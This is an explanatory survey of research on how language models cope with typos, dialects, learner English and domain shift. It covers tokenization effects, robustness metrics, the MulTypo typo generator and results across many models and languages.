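# Robustness of language models to typos, dialect and scarce domain data

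## Noise, dialect and domain shift: what they are and how robustness is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, translate and summarise. Most of the training text is edited prose, in a standard language, about well-covered subjects. Everyday input differs from it in at least three ways: people mistype, write in dialect, and ask about subjects on which few documents exist. Robustness is how little the model's performance changes when the form or subject of the input changes but the task stays the same.

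*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question asking which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface. A typist who hits a neighbouring key might write "expkains". Someone from Yorkshire might ask why "t'ice" melted quicker on "t'metal". A repair technician might ask how long one make of shop freezer should run its defrost cycle, which only the maker's service manual specifies.

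"Expkains" is an accidental error that its writer would correct on sight, and the next slip will be somewhere else. "T'ice" follows a rule for shortening "the" that other speakers in the region also use, so they see nothing to correct. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish artificial alterations of text from dialect, the language of real communities. The distinction affects which remedies are appropriate. A spell-checker helps the typist, but a program that rewrites Yorkshire English into standard English treats a person's ordinary speech as a fault. The technician's question illustrates domain shift, which is a difference in subject matter, vocabulary or document type between the training text and the text the model is used on. The question is well formed, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, and rewording the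 question won't supply that knowledge.

Real messages mix noise, dialect and domain shift, so experimenters usually alter one at a time. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) sorts such alterations by linguistic level. Spelling, capitals and punctuation belong to orthography. Replacing "new" with "brand-new" changes morphology, and putting "Billy beat Tommy" into the passive changes syntax. Synonyms and negation come under semantics, and connecting words under discourse. The last linguistic level, language varieties, covers casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, in which "He would not say no" becomes "He dun wan say no". This change affects spelling, vocabulary and grammar together, whereas a typo affects only orthography. The scheme does not cover domain shift, because that involves a new subject rather than altered wording.

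### From letters to tokens

A single wrong letter can matter because most models don't receive text letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values that represents the token in all later computation. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may store whole and another may build from "dog" and "s".

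Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts with single characters and a mark for the end of each word. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Their toy example has "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, in "newest" and "widest", and no pair occurs more often, so the first merge produces "es". The next two produce "est" and then "est" with the end mark attached. The most frequent pair is now "l" and "o", with seven occurrences, so the next merges produce "lo" and then "low". After eight merges, "newest" is a single symbol. The designer chooses only the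 number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

The tokenizer processes a new text by splitting each word into characters and applying the merges it has learned. The strength of this method is that it can handle words that were not in the toy text, such as "lowest", which it splits into "low" and "est". If a typo swaps two letters of "newest" to give "newset", the merges that build "est" no longer apply, and the tokenizer produces five symbols ("new", "s", "e", "t" and the end mark) instead of one.

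The same thing happens in working models. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". "Young" is one token, but the misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", so the model receives the vectors for a pronoun and a fragment instead of the vector for "young". Very common misspellings may fare better, since a tokenizer built from web text can have a token for "teh", though this varies between tokenizers. Rare dialect spellings are likely to be split too.

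Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures how much a tokenizer breaks up words. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured 1.24 tokens per word for GPT-3.5's tokenizer on clean English and 2.23 after adding keyboard typos. Even deleting letters raised fertility, although it made the text shorter.

Breaking words into more pieces does not always cause more errors, however. Zhu and colleagues gave 100 school arithmetic problems to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It solved 95% of them in clean form, 91% with misreadings typical of scanned documents, and 79% with swapped letters, even though the misreadings broke up more words than the swaps did. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the familiar kind of pieces that scanning errors leave.

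### Measuring the loss

The absolute drop is the score on clean input minus the score on altered input, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − altered score) / clean score

The two can rank models in opposite orders. Zhu and colleagues put keyboard typos into 10% of the words in four sets of test questions and averaged the results. Two of the models they tested compare as follows.

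| Model | Clean | With typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 points | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 11.2 points | 19.0% |

GPT-5.4 is less robust than Mistral-7B by absolute drop, because it loses more correct answers per hundred questions, but more robust by relative drop, because Mistral-7B loses a larger share of its clean score. Altıntaş and colleagues report relative drops because their models start from different clean scores, which seems fairer for comparing models. A user who wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect needs the absolute drop.

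Neither measure corrects for guessing. Two of the four question sets offer two possible answers, one offers four and the arithmetic set is open-ended, so random guessing would average about 31%. GPT-5.4 lost roughly a quarter of its margin above that level, and Mistral-7B lost about two fifths. A model that scores near chance on clean text can look robust simply because its accuracy has little room to fall. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a comparison of 41 models at sorting user requests by purpose, therefore limits its discussion of typos to the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30%. High clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness. The most accurate model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3, though the test used only one random set of typos.

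Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers, because gains offset losses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and rewording them turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only two points, but ten people who would have had a correct answer now get a wrong one. Tran and colleagues report these harmful flips as a percentage of the paired questions, here 10%. Otmakhova and colleagues count flips in both directions, here 18%, reasoning that a model that succeeds only after a rewording also depends on the wording.

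By that two-way count, Singlish caused more flips than misspelling on all four tasks for which the main *FLUKE* results give figures. The average flip rate was 3.0% for Singlish and 0.8% for misspelling on school arithmetic, and 12.8% and 5.8% on following instructions. The larger Llama model was less affected by both, but the improvement was greater for misspelling. On the arithmetic problems, flips fell from 10% with 8 billion parameters to 2% with 405 billion for misspelling, and from 10% to 6% for Singlish. Each test had about 100 items, so the smaller differences reflect only a few questions. GPT-4o also wrote the Singlish, and on these two tasks human reviewers checked only whether the problem was still solvable and whether its answer had changed. Some of the flips may therefore come from odd rewriting.

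The low spelling figures contrast with the 14.7 points that GPT-5.4 lost, and much of the gap probably comes from how the tests were built. Otmakhova and colleagues kept each change minimal and had people check it. Zhu and colleagues used a program to corrupt every tenth word, including numerals. A swap that turns 48 into 84 violates task preservation, the condition that the altered prompt still contains what the original answer requires. Among arithmetic problems that four smaller models had solved in clean form, letter swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they hit a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise.

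### How the problem changed size

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) measured how misspellings affect translation systems that predate today's language models. It tested systems that worked from characters and one, Nematus, that used byte-pair encoding. The output was scored by BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation. From German to English, one keyboard typo in every word lowered the score of Nematus from 34.2 to 0.6 and that of a fully character-level system from 30.0 to 3.0. Natural misspellings, collected from Wikipedia revisions and learners' writing and inserted in about 40% of the words, lowered the scores to 10.7 and 12.7 respectively. Working from characters evidently did not protect systems trained only on clean text. A typo in every word is far harsher than ordinary writing, but a German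 speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that the systems could not.

Later models are much more robust to typos. Peters and Martins estimated how much translation quality would fall if every word of an English text had two letters swapped. On COMET, a quality score on which clean translations into German earned 85 to 89 points, a conventional system would lose about 74 points and GPT-3.5 about 4. None of the openly available models in their comparison had training aimed at robustness. Size alone does not explain the improvement, since one multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters would lose nearly as much as the conventional one, while another of about the same size would lose much less.

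Much stronger models still lose some performance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, by roughly 2%. In Zhu and colleagues' typo test, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with extended reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on (the figure in the table above).

### Ways to reduce the loss

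Belinkov and Bisk also tried data augmentation, which means making extra training text by altering existing text or generating new text from it. This helped mainly with the type of noise used in training. Training a simple French-to-English model on keyboard typos raised its score on such typos from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on natural misspellings only rose from 12.6 to 13.2. Training on natural misspellings instead raised the score on those to 27.5, but the score on keyboard typos was only 5.3. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports the improvement named in its title, while Peters and Martins describe the question as open.

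Continued pretraining trains a finished model further on next-token prediction, using new text such as service manuals. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Both can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

Either kind of training can adjust every parameter or use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original parameters and learn a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of parameters, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

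Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt without changing the model. A search program finds them when a question arrives, so the technician's freezer manual has to be in the searchable collection but does not need to have been in the training text.

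## Keyboard typos in twelve languages: the MulTypo study

Testing whether these remedies work requires typos like the ones people make. Most typo tests have used English, and many change letters while ignoring where the keys are. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced MulTypo, a program that generates typos based on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages: Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. It does not cover Chinese because Chinese typists usually enter the sound of a word and then pick characters from a list, which leads to different kinds of typos.

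### How MulTypo makes a typo

The user sets a typo rate. MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos. At a rate of 40%, the ten-word sentence "The baker sold three loaves to my neighbour before noon" gets four typos.

For each typo, the program chooses a word, a letter and a type of edit. Longer words get more typos, so a word's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square root of its length. "Neighbour" has nine letters and a weight of 3, while "sold" has four letters and a weight of 2, so "neighbour" is 1.5 times as likely to receive the typo. MulTypo skips digits and number words such as "three" so that a maths problem keeps its original answer.

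Suppose the first draw is "loaves". People rarely mistype the first letter of a word, so "l" has a weight of zero. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the letters between them rise in equal steps: 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175. The weights add up to 0.75, so the chance of hitting the "e" is 0.175 / 0.75, or 23%. The program then draws one of four edits. Here is one possible outcome for the whole sentence:

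| Edit | Chance | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | Use the key to the left or right in the same row | loaves → loavrs |
| Deletion | 28.25% | Leave the letter out | baker → baer |
| Transposition | 28.25% | Swap two neighbouring letters that different hands type | before → beofre |
| Insertion | 15.25% | Add a neighbouring key after the right one | neighbour → neigfhbour |

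The sentence now reads "The baer sold three loavrs to my neigfhbour beofre noon". The program can swap the "f" and "o" in "before" because the left hand types "f" and the right hand types "o", but it can't swap the "r" and the final "e" because the left hand types both. After each typo, the program halves the weight of the word it changed, so "loaves" falls from 2.45 to 1.22 and later typos tend to fall in other words. The downloadable version, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, can also use the keys above and below the correct one.

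### The test of naturalness

Liu and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge typos in seven of the languages. Each participant saw 30 sentences and marked the typos in each one as natural or unnatural. Half the sentences had typos from MulTypo and half had typos from a naive generator, which makes the same four types of edit but ignores keyboard layout.

English readers accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. The gap was narrower in Russian, at 9.7 against 7.7, but still statistically significant. The differences in German, French, Greek and Hindi were also significant. Arabic readers accepted 6.0 MulTypo sentences and 6.6 naive ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in all twelve languages, MulTypo did better in eleven, and Arabic again showed no significant difference.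 One possible reason for the Arabic results is that MulTypo divides every keyboard between the hands as English typists do, which may suit Arabic badly, but the study does not test this.

Even in English, readers found a third of the MulTypo sentences unnatural, and they accepted fewer sentences as the typo rate rose. So the tests at typo rates of 40% and 70% are better seen as stress tests than as samples of ordinary typing. MulTypo also imitates only physical keyboards, but much everyday typing happens on phones, where autocorrect introduces its own errors.

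### Eighteen models under typos

The researchers tested 18 openly available models, covering three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 in both base and instruction-tuned versions. A base model only continues text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were trained on text in many languages, and OLMo 2 mainly on English. All 18 models are small by the standards of 2026. The next section gives results for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, on MulTypo typos.

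The study used five tasks. In XNLI, an inference test, the model classifies the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Belebele consists of multiple-choice questions about a passage, MMMLU of exam questions, MGSM of school maths problems and Flores200 of sentences to translate. The study added typos to the test items and to the three worked examples before each one, but not to the instructions.

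A typo rate of 10% lowered the average scores of the instruction-tuned models as follows. The points in brackets are calculated from the published scores and relative drops.

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
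| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. The relative drops in score support this for Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, but Qwen3 shows no steady trend. In absolute points, the largest and smallest Gemma 3 models lost almost exactly the same amount, although their average scores without typos were about 61 and 24. The smallest model may have been too close to guessing on the multiple-choice tasks to lose more.

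Typos also hurt performance on some tasks more than others. Qwen3 scored almost the same on XNLI with 10% typos as without, and OLMo 2 lost less than ten points on it even at 70%. On maths, Qwen3's score fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest typo rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can often classify a sentence pair from its general sense, whereas a misreading early in a calculation affects every later step.

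Part of this contrast comes from guessing, though, because XNLI offers three answers and a model that guesses scores about 33%. In a separate run on English, French, German and Hindi, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, and from 53.8% to 38.8% on maths. Allowing for guessing, inference was the more fragile task for this model. It lost more than half of its margin over guessing on XNLI but only 28% of its score on maths, where guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

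Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to typos. At a 40% typo rate, the tuned Gemma 3 models fell from about 48% to 33% on maths, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. This is weak evidence that tuning harms robustness, because the tuned models started with higher scores.

More worked examples did not make the models more robust to typos either. The researchers tried none, one, three and five. Scores for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 rose up to three examples, but the gap between clean and misspelled input hardly changed. OLMo 2's scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The examples contained typos at the same rate as the test questions, but their answers were left intact, so the models had demonstrations of correct answers to misspelled questions.

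School maths problems have been on the web for years, so models may have seen some of them in training. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the three Qwen3 models in five languages on 60 harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Accuracy again fell as typos increased, but it fell less for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the two smaller ones. It fell more in Russian, and especially in Bengali, than in English, German and French. With 60 problems per language, one problem changes accuracy by 1.7 points, so small differences mean little.

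### Differences between languages

The next table gives the relative drop in score at a 10% typo rate for the eight languages with at least three of the tasks. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
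| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet, and they describe English as consistently the most robust. Their figures support this for Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, but Qwen3's performance dropped more in English than in French, German or Russian. Russian also fits their explanation poorly, because it has a great deal of text on the web but had the largest drop in two of the three model families.

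The languages are also hard to compare because they were tested on different mixes of tasks. Greek had no maths or exam questions, which may be why typos appear to affect it so little. Bengali had maths but not XNLI. OLMo 2's drop in Bengali is probably small because its score without typos was only 20.3. Tokenizers also affect the comparison, because they tend to split words in languages such as Bengali into more pieces even before typos are added, for reasons given in the section on fourteen models.

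The translation results avoid some of these difficulties because the task stays the same. The typos are always in the source text, so they are in English when the model translates from English and in the other language when it translates into English. All three model families were more robust to the English typos. The difference was clearest for languages with less training text and their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian.

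### How much the generator matters

Liu and colleagues also compared MulTypo with the naive generator and with WikiTypo, a collection of real corrections. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built WikiTypo from the edit history of random Wikipedia pages, pairing each misspelled word with its correction. Such a collection can only include misspellings that someone fixed. The edit history rarely contained misspelled names, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had to use a keyboard generator for one of their test sets, which consists largely of names.

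The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B scored as follows on the maths problems in English, French, German and Hindi:

| Typo rate | Naive edits | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

At a 70% typo rate, the same model on the same problems keeps most of its ability or very little of it, depending on how the typos were produced. MulTypo was the mildest of the three methods in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three typo rates, although Liu and colleagues describe it as generally falling between the other two in severity. They suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appeared in their training data. If that fully explained the results, the Wikipedia edits should have been the mildest, since people made them, but at 70% they did nearly as much damage as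 the naive edits.

Some of that damage comes from changes to the meaning of the problems. WikiTypo includes corrections that swapped one word for another with a different meaning, and putting the wrong word into a maths problem can change its answer. The naive edits may also have changed answers by altering numbers. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, but Liu and colleagues do not state whether the naive generator does.

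A more controlled comparison suggests that it matters little whether typos follow the keyboard layout. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) left all numbers intact and varied only which wrong letter replaced the right one. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen3 8B and phi-4. Scores over six sets of questions fell by an average of 3.07 points when the wrong letter came from a neighbouring key and 3.61 when it was arbitrary. The difference, about half a point, is statistically significant but far too small to explain a gap of 27 points, even allowing for the heavier noise in the 70% test.

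How the typos are spread across words is a better candidate. In a further test on two models, Hu and colleagues found that three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%. A reader can still guess "loavrs", but three errors make a short word much harder to recognize. MulTypo's halving rule spreads the errors out, and a generator without such a rule would put several errors in the same word more often.

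Whether typos can alter numbers probably matters most on maths. Zhu and colleagues, whose generator can corrupt numerals, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5 9B on English school maths. The four models averaged 61.9% with keyboard typos in 5% of the words and 19.1% with typos in 30%. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, scored twice the latter figure at MulTypo's 70% typo rate. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but like the table above, it suggests that a typo rate means little without knowing which parts of the text the typos could change.

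### Typos in Yorùbá questions

Typo rates also need care, because studies measure them in different units. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) tested three stronger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Yorùbá, a language with over 40 million speakers. It altered 10% to 40% of the characters, whereas MulTypo's rate is a share of the words. A five-letter word has about a 41% chance of containing an error when 10% of characters are altered, and about a 92% chance at 40%. The mildest condition in the Yorùbá study is therefore closer to MulTypo's 40% than to its 10%.

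There are more ways to mistype Yorùbá because accents distinguish words. "Ògún" is a god, "ogun" means war and "ogún" means twenty. One question was about the meaning of "ọmọlúàbí", the Yorùbá ideal of good character. When typos changed this to "ọmilaubi", the model replied that it did not recognise the word as Yorùbá.

The researchers wrote 50 questions and made 48 misspelled versions of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three models tested, graded the answers from 1 to 5. At a 10% typo rate, all three models scored 4.8 or 4.9 for comprehension. They scored between 4.2 and 4.5 at 20%, and between 2.1 and 2.3 at 40%. Their fluency scores never fell below 4.0, so they still wrote good Yorùbá when they had not understood the questions. When the researchers translated the questions into English and added typos in the same way, comprehension stayed high.

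The models differed in how they handled questions they could not interpret. At 40%, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer or asked for clarification 59% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking for clarification may well be the best response to an unreadable question, but the grading probably counts it as a failure of comprehension. The study had no human readers, so it is unclear how many of the questions at 40% a Yorùbá speaker could still understand. The difference from English is convincing because both languages received the same treatment, but the low scores at 40% may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

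### Typos in the instruction

All these experiments put typos into the material the model has to work on. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) kept the text for translation clean and instead misspelled the translation request, as in "Tranzlate dhiss from English". They were interested in people who write English as a second language, so they also tried simplified phrasing and casual wording. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, EuroLLM 9B and TowerInstruct 7B on three language pairs with 500 passages each.

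For each kind of error, the researchers calculated the correlation between translation quality and the altered request's similarity to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell in step with every increase in error, and 0 that the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.75 for spelling by ear, 0.49 for common spelling mistakes and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. These figures measure how consistently quality fell, not how far. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the choice between four correctly spelled requests usually affected quality more than the errors did. With one short request, common spelling mistakes had no measurable relation to quality.

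Much of the drop in scores came from unwanted output rather than worse translation. As errors increased, the models more often repeated the source sentence, added remarks such as "here is your translation" or answered in the wrong language. Automatic scoring penalises the extra text, although a person could ignore it. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected a poorer translation. The models often managed to translate even when the request was gibberish such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm", because the names of the two languages and the text itself were still legible and made the task easy to guess. A maths problem contains no such clues to a number that a typo has changed.

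## Typos combined with other changes, and whether the question survives

Someone writing in English as a second language (ESL) may leave out an article and hit a wrong key in the same sentence. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested whether the results for each problem alone predict what happens when both occur together. This Harvard group made its typos with MulTypo, a program built by a different Liu and colleagues.

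### Four versions of each question

The researchers compared four versions of every test item: the original in standard English, a rewrite that imitates learner English, the original with typos, and the rewrite with typos added. The correct answer, the scoring method and the model's settings stayed the same. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

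Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, describe the program that makes the rewrites. They ran a grammar checker over essays by learners with ten first languages and listed the errors that were significantly associated with each language. To rewrite a question, a language model first replaces advanced words with simple ones. It then works through one language's list in random order and makes each error that it judges could occur in the sentence. After each edit, a second model compares the new sentence with the old one, and the program discards the edit if the meaning seems to have changed. In one example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert".

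Liu, Yang and colleagues used the beginner level and eight of the ten lists. They stress that a label such as "Arabic" identifies a set of edits and does not describe how Arabic speakers write English.

### The interaction score

The interaction score δ compares the two separate drops with the drop when both changes are present:

δ = (Δ_ESL + Δ_typo) − Δ_combined

Each Δ is an absolute drop from the clean score, and δ is the sum of the two separate drops minus the combined drop. A positive δ means that the combined drop is smaller than the sum. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% in clean form, 71.7% after the Arabic rewrite, 91.0% with typos at a rate of 70%, and 64.6% with both. The drops are 25.1, 5.8 and 32.2 points, so δ is 30.9 − 32.2 = −1.3, and the combined drop is 1.3 points larger than the sum. Equivalently, typos lowered the score by 5.8 points on the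 original problems and by 7.1 points on the rewritten ones, a difference of 1.3 points.

| Model | Clean | Rewrite | Typos | Both | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% | 64.6% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 69.6% | 88.9% | 62.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% | 44.0% | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 37.2% | +1.5 |

Typos lowered the small models' scores by about three times as many points as the large models' scores. The rewrite lowered all four models' scores by nearly the same amount, between 22 and 27 points, which is odd if the loss reflects how well a model copes with unusual English.

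If the losses from typos and from the rewrite were independent, δ would be positive, because typos cannot cause a model to fail a problem that it already fails after the rewrite. GPT-5.2 kept 74% of its clean score after the rewrite and 94% with typos. Under independence, it would keep 74% of 94% of its clean score with both changes, which gives an accuracy of 67.4% and a δ of +1.5. Its actual accuracy was about three points lower. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 41.2%, four points above the actual score. Typos therefore did somewhat more harm to rewritten problems than independence would predict, even for a model with a positive δ.

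### Where the effects add up

Across all 96 combinations of model, language setting and typo rate on GSM8K, δ averaged 0.1 points and stayed between −3.1 and +4.0. The drops were also nearly additive on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, with δ averaging +0.9 points.

On MMLU, the exam questions, the combined drop was within 1.3 points of the sum for three of the models, but 11.2 points smaller than the sum for Llama. Llama's δ hardly varied with the typo rate, which would make sense if any alteration cost Llama the same 11 points or so, because the sum would count that loss twice. If Llama had instead been so close to guessing that it had little left to lose, δ should have grown with the typo rate. The fixed loss might come from answers in a form that the scoring program could not read, though the study does not test this.

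The open-ended tests gave less regular results. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model chooses between the tested model's reply and a reference reply, the combined drop exceeded the sum by 1.8 points on average. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 5, δ ranged from +0.12 for Qwen to −0.15 for DeepSeek.

Liu, Yang and colleagues rightly conclude that neither separate test can replace a test of the combination. For maths, however, the sum of the two separate drops was a good estimate of the combined drop, so a developer who has measured both on such a task would learn little more from testing the combination.

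Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score most on IFEval, which tests whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can check, such as including a given keyword. A reply counts as correct only if it obeys every instruction. At a typo rate of 70%, GPT-5.2's score fell 25.5 points, from 78.4% to 52.9%, while the rewrites lowered it by 14.1 points. The other three models also lost more from typos (13 to 19 points) than from rewrites (1 to 7 points). The same typo rate lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 5.8 points on maths and 0.9 on AlpacaFarm.

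This is probably because the exact wording is part of the task on IFEval. If a typo turns the required keyword "harbour" into "hatbour", a model that copies the typo fails the check. On AlpacaFarm, a reply that addresses the general request can still win the comparison.

The AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench results depend on how well the judging model agrees with people. Members of the research team graded 96 MT-Bench replies, and the correlation between their ranking and the judge's was 0.44. Liu, Yang and colleagues call this moderate, but it is weak support for comparing small drops in score. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by 0.90 points on average, while the average drops from rewrites or severe typos alone were between 0.19 and 0.52 points.

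The judge's scores also differed from human scores in a direction that could exaggerate the effect of typos. The judge scored replies to clean questions 0.37 points higher than people did, and replies to misspelled questions 0.32 points lower. A bias of that size would create an apparent drop of about 0.7 points even if the replies were equally good. Each figure comes from only 24 replies, and the first could be due to chance. On AlpacaFarm, the judge and the human raters made the same choice in 69 of 96 comparisons.

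### How many questions survived

These results suggest that language models are fragile, provided the alterations preserved the task. To check this, two members of the research team compared altered prompts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt counted as preserved only if it kept both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task.

By this standard, between 60% and 73% of the rewrites preserved the task, depending on the language setting. For typos, the share was 88% at the lowest rate, 77% at the middle rate and 63% at the highest. Many of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers to questions that had changed.

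Subtracting the share of damaged prompts from the drop in accuracy does not give a valid measure of fragility. At the highest typo rate, raters found 37% of prompts damaged, but GPT-5.2 lost only 5.8 points on maths, so the remainder would be negative. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the raters' percentages give equal weight to six tests and come from 45 original prompts, only ten of which were maths problems. Typos probably damage maths problems less than most, because MulTypo does not change numbers. A model can also answer a damaged question correctly by guessing or by working out what the writer meant, especially when the answer options are intact. It would also have got some of the damaged questions wrong without the typos.

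The percentages also depend heavily on the sample. In a separate check of prompts with both changes, raters found the task preserved in 92%, 79% and 71% of cases at the three typo rates. This check used only 12 original prompts, and Liu, Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures. Such a comparison would wrongly suggest that adding a few typos to a rewrite restores its lost meaning.

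### What the rewrites remove

The edits give a better idea of what went wrong. For each setting, the next table shows GPT-5.2's drop on GSM8K without typos, the average number of edits per maths problem, and whether the list of errors includes leaving out the subject of a sentence. The last two come from Lee and colleagues.

| Setting | Edits per problem | Can omit the subject | GPT-5.2's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
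| Arabic | 3.06 | yes | 25.1 points |
| Portuguese | 3.30 | yes | 24.7 points |
| Spanish | 3.53 | yes | 24.2 points |
| Russian | 3.53 | yes | 21.2 points |
| Mandarin | 2.02 | yes | 20.8 points |
| Japanese | 3.20 | no | 16.2 points |
| German | 2.15 | no | 15.3 points |
| French | 1.15 | no | 9.4 points |

The five settings that can omit the subject have the five largest drops. The number of edits explains less, because the Mandarin setting makes fewer edits than the Japanese one but has a larger drop. In a maths problem about three children, if "Ann has five more marbles than Tom" becomes "Has five more marbles than Tom", the sentence no longer identifies the child. Speakers of languages that allow such omissions do make this error in English, but usually where the listener can tell whom they mean, whereas the program omits subjects even where the reader cannot tell who is meant.

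The model that checks meaning is poorly suited to catching these losses. It is instructed to look for missing keywords and changed numbers, and to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions. If an edit turns "the price rose to 30 dollars" into "the price rose 30 dollars", the keywords and the number still match, but the answer is different. Lee and colleagues had people review 200 outputs that the checker had accepted, and about one in six of these outputs had lost the original meaning. Most settings make two or more edits per problem, so the losses can accumulate.

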